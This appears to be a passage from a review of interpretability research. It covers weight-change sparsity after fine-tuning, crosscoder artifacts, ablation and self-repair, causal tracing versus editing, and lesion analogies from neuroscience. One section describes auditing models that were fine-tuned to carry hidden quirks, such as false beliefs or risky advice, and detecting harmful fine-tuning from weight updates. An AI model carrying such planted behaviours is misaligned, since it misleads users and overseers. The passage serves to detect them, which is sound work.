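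This is good evidence that the change is spread widely, but "four groups" makes the explanation sound more specific than it is. The groups cover more than half of the neurons, and the researchers chose those neurons because they had moved in the helpful direction. The analysis also depends on using a single direction to represent toxicity. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, so the neurons no longer fit neatly into groups.

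### Counting the weights that changed

If training methods changed the weights in different ways, a researcher could identify the method by comparing a model's weights before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show such a difference. The paper compared published models before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning (in which the paper included DPO and similar methods) left 68.5–96% unchanged. The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the model.

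Mukherjee and colleagues proposed that few weights change when the training data resemble what the model already produces. In their control experiments, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. These results already suggested that the training method was not the reason so few weights changed.

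Later work pointed to rounding. Developers usually store and run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A stored weight changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so that weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. The training program usually adds up these steps in a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, but the model computes with the rounded copy.

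In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five models and found that about 99% of the weights received a training signal at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same gap between precise and rounded weights in five versions of reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion weights. An unchanged weight in a published model may therefore have received a training signal at every step.

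The size of the steps depends on the learning rate, which developers choose. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found that, among the models Mukherjee and colleagues had compared, the median learning rate was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning and preference training. They then trained small models to match a larger model's predictions, using two learning rates and answers written by either the small model or the larger one. At the lower rate, 85–90% of the weights stayed almost unchanged, compared with 52–60% at a rate five times higher. Who wrote the answers made little difference, and in every matched comparison the larger model's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as the small model's.

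This counts against the idea that training on familiar data leaves most weights unchanged. But the two models came from the same family, so the larger model's answers may have been fairly familiar to the smaller one. The experiment also didn't use rewards, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning would change the same number of weights at the same learning rate. The number of weights changed also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain stochastic gradient descent changed far fewer weights in reinforcement learning than AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser.

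Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are, but argue that it can't fully explain the sparsity. Using a count designed for bfloat16, they still found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged in published models, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the sparsity disappeared. However, many of the same weights had visibly changed across five models that started from the same weights but learned from different data with different algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

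Zhu and colleagues attribute these locations to the starting model. When they rotated parts of the model without changing its function, much as the matrix Q did in the linear network, the excess overlap disappeared. The pattern of changed weights thus depends on the model's position on its solution manifold before fine-tuning, and that position is unrelated to the fine-tuning method.

The changed weights are not uniquely important either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that retraining only those weights produced nearly the same model as training all of them. But according to *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), randomly chosen subsets are also enough for reinforcement learning, provided that smaller subsets get higher learning rates.

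The number of unchanged weights still allows a rough guess about how a model was trained. Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates (above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs), so developers have to keep its steps small. It is therefore unlikely to change nearly every weight on its own. Finding few changed weights doesn't rule out supervised fine-tuning, which can also use small steps. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists a model whose supervised fine-tuning left 60% of the weights unchanged, well within Zhu and colleagues' range for reinforcement learning.

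### The direction of the weight change

The count ignores which way the weights moved. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, asked whether the direction identifies the training method. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on the same set of solutions to mathematics problems using six objectives. Three of these were ordinary supervised fine-tuning on every solution, training on only the correct solutions, and training with each solution weighted by its reward. These three produced almost parallel weight changes, with cosines of about 0.97, and the resulting models solved 87–88% of school mathematics problems. Someone who saw only the final weights would have had little chance of telling whether the training had used a reward.

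Repeating the *same* objective with a different random seed changed the direction much more. The cosine between two such runs was between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate. This happened because Nikolich and colleagues used LoRA, a common shortcut that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product BA of two thin matrices and starts A at random. The weight changes from the two runs had nearly the same output direction (a similarity of 0.99) but different input directions (0.07). Even so, blending the two changes in equal parts worked about as well as using either one. As in the linear networks, different weights gave much the same function.

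DPO changed the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the changes from supervised fine-tuning. So did reinforcement learning in which the model wrote new answers as it learned. When a similar reward-based objective used the fixed set of solutions, the cosine between its weight change and that from supervised fine-tuning was about 0.74. Much of the difference therefore seems to be due to the source of the answers rather than the use of a reward.

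Differences in training also complicate this comparison. DPO used a learning rate ten times lower than the other objectives and about forty times fewer examples. In a separate test, changing the learning rate tenfold reduced the cosine between two runs of supervised fine-tuning to about 0.55. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Nikolich and colleagues leave a comparison at equal learning rates to future work.

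### Features that only seem to be new

Researchers also compare what a model represents before and after training, which they call *model diffing*. A popular tool, the *crosscoder*, learns a dictionary of features, ideally one per understandable concept, and uses it to reconstruct the activity of both the base model and the fine-tuned chat model. For a given text, each feature j has a strength fⱼ that the two models share, but it has a separate direction in each model, **d**ⱼ(base) and **d**ⱼ(chat). If **d**ⱼ(base) has zero length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model, as though fine-tuning had created it.

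Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features also exist in the base model. To keep its descriptions simple, the standard crosscoder pays a penalty for each feature it uses:

fⱼ(|**d**ⱼ(base)| + |**d**ⱼ(chat)|).

This penalty can make an old concept look new. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. Describing it with one shared feature gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Describing it with two features, one only in the base model and one only in the chat model, also gives a penalty of 2. Because the penalties are equal, the crosscoder may learn the two separate features, and the chat-only one would then look like a concept that fine-tuning added.

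The other problem affects concepts that are weak in the base model. Suppose a concept's length in that model is only 0.1, and the penalty is 0.2 times the length. The crosscoder leaves the concept out of its description of the base model, because doing so adds 0.01 to the squared error but saves 0.02 in penalty. The concept then looks as if fine-tuning introduced it, when fine-tuning only strengthened it.

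To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature helped to explain the base model's activity. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed this test. A version of the crosscoder that keeps a limited number of the strongest features and does not penalise length directly made far fewer of these errors. Its chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

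A crosscoder can thus indicate a change in representation that never happened, even with complete data from both models. Similarly, missing cells in a recording can make a stable hippocampal code appear to drift, but the crosscoder's error comes from the analysis rather than the recording.

A feature may appear in the fine-tuned model only because the researcher used new text that would have activated it in the base model as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a way to separate the effect of new text from the effect of changed weights. Researchers first learn a dictionary of features on the base model. They then update it in three stages, using the base model with the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model with the original data, and the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. If a feature changes in the first stage, where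 only the text is new, that change can't be evidence that the weights changed.

### Recovering what a model learned

Comparing activity works especially well when the fine-tuning was narrow. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and another group of colleagues examined 33 models, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activity across the texts. They then translated this average difference into words or added it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model wrote.

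The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. For the model with false beliefs about baking, it produced words such as "culinary". When the researchers added it while the model was writing a joke about a barista and a physicist, the joke turned into baking instructions. They also gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. The agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

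One model learned a preference for cats from training on nothing but sequences of numbers. The difference in activity still produced the word "cat", so the method recovered what the model had learned rather than the content of its training data. The word does not show how lists of numbers could have taught the model this preference.

The trace also depends on how narrow the training was. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, in which the model adds the shared subject of its training data to everything it processes. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well. So a clear trace is good evidence of what a model learned, but its absence doesn't rule out such training.

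Tools developed since then have made the subject easier to recover. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adapted the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning by prioritising directions that differ between the models. In ten test models, it found features that caused the fine-tuned behaviour, and it performed about as well as methods without a dictionary. Looking inside the model isn't always necessary. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) found that asking a language model to describe differences between the two models' outputs worked about as well as a method based on internal features.

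Changes in the weights can also show what a model was trained on. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a test that uses only these changes. In models with 7 to 32 billion weights, the test measured how much of the training had taught the model to comply with harmful requests, and distinguished this from exposure to such requests. Individual training examples are much harder to identify. *WildTrace* (2026) tested methods for deciding whether a model had trained on a given example. On one set of questions, the best method scored 0.758 after supervised fine-tuning but only 0.544 after DPO and 0.491 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

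None of these successes shows how a model was trained. The AI agent had to name the training objective, not the method, and the weight-based test for harmful compliance covered only supervised fine-tuning. To test fairly whether the method can be recovered, researchers could repeat Nayebi and colleagues' experiment on fine-tuned models, varying the data, learning rate, optimiser and number of steps independently of the method. If the classifier succeeded only when each method was used with its customary learning rate, it would have learned to recognise developers' usual settings rather than the method itself.

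## Removing or editing one part of a network

The changes described so far in language models came from training. Researchers can also change a model themselves and see how its answers differ, much as neuroscientists enlarged rats' cortical maps or weakened synapses with light. They can switch off any part of a language model for a single answer and then restore it exactly. But other parts often make up for the loss, even though the weights stay fixed and the model has no chance to learn.

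### Direct and total effects

Each layer of a language model also contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Like neurons, they add their output to the model's running list of numbers. The model finally converts this list into a score for every possible next token, so each score is roughly a sum of contributions from all the components.

To *ablate* a component, researchers run the model normally and record its activity, then run it again on the same text but replace the component's output with zeros, its average output, or its output on an unrelated text. Later layers use the altered list, and the researchers compare the final scores from the two runs. *Activation patching* generalizes this procedure by copying any piece of activity from one run into another. Researchers can also restore a piece of normal activity in a run with a corrupted input to see whether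 the right answer returns.

A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the right answer's score while everything else stays fixed. The *total effect* of removing it also includes changes in later layers. Suppose a component directly adds 2.0 to the score. If later layers contribute 1.4 more when it is removed, the score falls by only 0.6. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*.

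The extra 1.4 could come from a backup component that was silent and is now active, or from a suppressor that was subtracting 1.4 in response to the first component and has now stopped. In both networks below, the other components bring the intact score to 10.0.

| | Network with a backup | Network with a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| First component removed | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Only the backup or suppressor removed | 10.0 | 11.4 |
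| Both removed | 8.0 | 9.4 |

Removing only the first component causes a drop of 0.6 in both networks, so it can't distinguish them. In the network with a suppressor, 0.6 is a fair measure of what the component normally contributes, because whenever it adds 2.0 it also triggers a subtraction of 1.4. In the network with a backup, the component normally contributes the full 2.0, and the drop measures only how much the network depends on it.

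### How much of the loss a language model restores

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the direct and total effects of ablating each layer in a Chinchilla language model with 7 billion weights. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a certain player plays. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer could also disrupt later computations. Around the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Some of this came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late layers of neurons that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. The model repaired itself in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off units at random during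 training, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In several model families, they found self-repair, where the rest of the model compensates for the ablated head, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, the rest of the model might make up for little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another.

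Part of the effect came from rescaling. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the running list by its size. Removing a component usually reduces that size, so the remaining contributions become larger after the division. In the example, a 2% increase would raise a score of 8.0 to 8.16 even if no later component changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. (They also give 30% as its share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.) A few neurons also contributed strongly by suppressing the answer less, but different neurons did so on different prompts. Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation.

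Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two core neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing the core's signal, they changed it in steps. At a dose λ of 1, a core neuron has its normal activity. At −1 it has the activity it would have for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. The contribution of a later component r to the verdict then roughly follows a straight line:

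E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The intercept own_r does not depend on the core, and the slope γ_r measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, the slope was negative, so the component's contribution rose as the core's signal fell. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between. These components therefore respond to the core all the time, rather than switching on only after it fails, and weakening the core changes their response in proportion.

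Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model, but their formula also fits a backup. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of −1.4, it describes the suppressor in the table, whose contribution goes from −1.4 to 0 as the dose falls from 1 to 0. With an intercept of 1.4 and the same slope, it describes the backup, whose contribution goes from 0 to 1.4. A straight line is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but not against a backup that contributes nothing in the intact model. The study also covers mainly one task, and its components all promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

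Evidence for backups comes from GPT-2 Small. When a sentence says that Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model favours "Mary" over "John" by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing those three together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

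Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely silent backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact model, with the same activity, the same gradient and the same effect when removed. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each head both with and without the main heads present. It identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

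Layers also counteract one another without any intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running list. In five of seven model families, many layers partly reversed the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer opposed it less, and sometimes contributed in the same direction instead. This could explain some self-repair but not all of it, because GPT-2 has well-documented backups but doesn't show this pattern.

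The same damage can also have very different effects in models of different sizes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. It estimated the effect, in each model, of removing heads that had directly contributed 0.5 to the margin.

| | Smallest model (410 million weights) | Largest model (12 billion weights) |
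|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Restored by the rest of the network | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Change in the margin | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Normal suppression of the right name | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Judged by their total effect, the heads would seem useless in the small model and important in the large one, although they contributed the same amount in both. Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the right name, because the large model had less of this suppression to release. Size can't be the only factor, because the Chinchilla model, with 7 billion weights, recovered about 70% of its losses, although on a different task and after losing whole layers.

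### A successful edit does not locate a memory

Ablating a component can make it seem less important than it is, and editing it can make it seem more important. To find where a model stores a fact, researchers often use a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. For example, they add noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer names Seattle as its location. They then restore the normal activity of a few layers at a time, and conclude that the layers that bring back "Seattle" carry the fact. The editing method ROME can then change the weights of one layer so that the model gives a different answer.

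In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layer where tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several different layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results increased this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13).

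ROME worked so well at every tested layer except the last that little variation was left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, and tested erasing or strengthening facts instead of replacing them. In these tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, but tracing still never explained more than an additional 3.2%.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to do so. Every layer adds to the same running list, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. The licking network can also be edited in more than one place. To get three licks for the light instead of two, an experimenter can raise the input weight from 1 to 1.5 or the readout weight from 2 to 3. Since either edit works, success doesn't show which weight changed when the animal first learned to lick.

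Tracing can also give inconsistent locations for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layers 12, 16 and 20 using three wordings of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a case in which edits seemed to show where a model stored information about truthfulness, but further tests undid that evidence. They used classifiers to pick the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Simple edits to those heads made the model more truthful, and similar edits to 16 random heads did much less. But when the researchers optimised the edits for each set of heads, the random sets often worked just as well, and both were about as effective as fine-tuning across all layers. Editing a single randomly chosen head was enough in 5 of 24 attempts. The first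 comparison had tested how well a simple edit suited each set of heads, not whether those heads stored anything about truthfulness.

In some models, tracing does identify good places to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing words instead of always writing from left to right. In one model, editing tended to work better in layers with stronger tracing results (a correlation of 0.98), but the relationship was much weaker in another (0.33). These correlations compare layers and don't show whether tracing identifies the best layer for each individual fact, which Hase and colleagues also tested.

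Location seems to matter more for erasing a fact than for changing an answer. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, trained models on private details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights. Leading methods for making a model forget mostly stopped the models from revealing the details, but the methods didn't specifically target the assigned weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple method restricted to the assigned weights erased the details much more durably. However, ordinary training doesn't confine facts like this, so an ordinary model may have no small set of weights to target.

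### Activity that never occurs naturally

Ablation and patching can put a network into a state it would never otherwise reach, and its response may then reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose the activities of two units normally stay within a circle of radius 1 centered on (0, 0), and a later unit becomes active only when their sum exceeds 1.5. Within the circle the sum is at most about 1.41, so the later unit stays silent. But if a researcher combines the first unit's activity from the normal pattern (1, 0) with the second unit's from the normal pattern (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and activates the later unit. If that unit then produces the answer the researcher predicted, the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network never normally uses.

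Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single units will eventually produce abnormal patterns for almost any shape of normal activity. They also found abnormal activity with three popular methods of intervention. They call abnormal activity harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. The two are hard to tell apart in a real network because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

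Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the rescaling fixed or not replacing outputs with zeros, which can greatly change the size of the running list. Using the component's output from another text disturbs the network less, but the combination may still be abnormal even if each part is normal, as in the circle example. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that setting a core neuron's activity to zero applies a different dose for every prompt. They therefore choose the dose themselves and trust their formula only for doses between −1 and 1, where the neuron's activity stays within its natural range.

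Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps patched activity close to normal patterns. In a model with 7 billion weights, this made the activity less abnormal without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They consider it only a first step, and it penalizes harmless differences as well as harmful ones.

### Silencing a brain area and destroying it

Interventions in brains can mislead in the same way. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) compared temporary inactivation with permanent lesions. Suddenly inactivating the motor cortex in rats disrupted a learned pattern of movements, and inactivating an area called NIf in zebra finches disrupted their song. Yet both skills recovered without further training after permanent lesions of the same areas.

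NIf sends signals to HVC, an area that controls song. Otchy and colleagues found that suddenly silencing NIf disturbed HVC's activity as well as the song. After NIf was lesioned, both recovered. The effect of silencing NIf didn't show that NIf stored the song, because the loss of input had temporarily disturbed HVC, which could work without NIf.

*Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports a different experiment on the same pathway. Shining light on the ends of NIf's axons in HVC for a fifth of a second did not measurably change the song of four birds, although the same technique had changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds. This need not contradict Otchy and colleagues, because the light briefly stimulated the axons and did not silence NIf.

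Recovery after a lesion doesn't prove that the lost area was irrelevant either, because another area may have taken over. *Methods matter*, a primer on ways of interfering with the brain, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals have lasting difficulties only if they permanently lose both areas, and passing ones if they lose just one. This matches the network with a backup, where the full loss appeared only after researchers removed both components. According to the primer, temporary lesions of these areas gave different results from permanent ones.

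Neural activity can recover slowly and incompletely even when behaviour returns to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silencing many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds severely disrupted their song for 30 to 90 days. After that, the birds again sang a song very similar to the original, but single neurons in HVC still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing.

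### Compensation with and without plasticity

Self-repair in a language model happens within one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output. The later layers respond through their existing connections, so restoring the removed component immediately restores the original score. Brains can also compensate through existing connections, within a fraction of a second, but over hours or weeks they can also change their synapses or the sensitivity of their neurons.

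The earlier example shows how to tell these apart. Suppose again that a component contributes 2.0 and the rest of the network makes up for 1.4 of that when the component is lost, either immediately through existing connections or gradually through plasticity.

| | Existing connections only | Plasticity only |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Just after removal | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Weeks later | 9.4 | 9.4 |
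| Just after the component returns | 10.0 | 11.4 |

Testing the network only after some weeks would give the same score in both cases. Testing it immediately would distinguish them, and so would restoring the component. Lesions are permanent, but an experimenter could silence an area for weeks and then release it. If behaviour overshot or was disrupted when the area came back, the rest of the brain had probably adjusted to its absence. If so, blocking plasticity during the silent period should prevent both the recovery and the later disruption.

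This kind of plasticity does not necessarily mean that the animal has learned anything. Otchy and colleagues' results are consistent with homeostasis gradually restoring HVC's usual activity, which could let the finches sing normally again without relearning the song.
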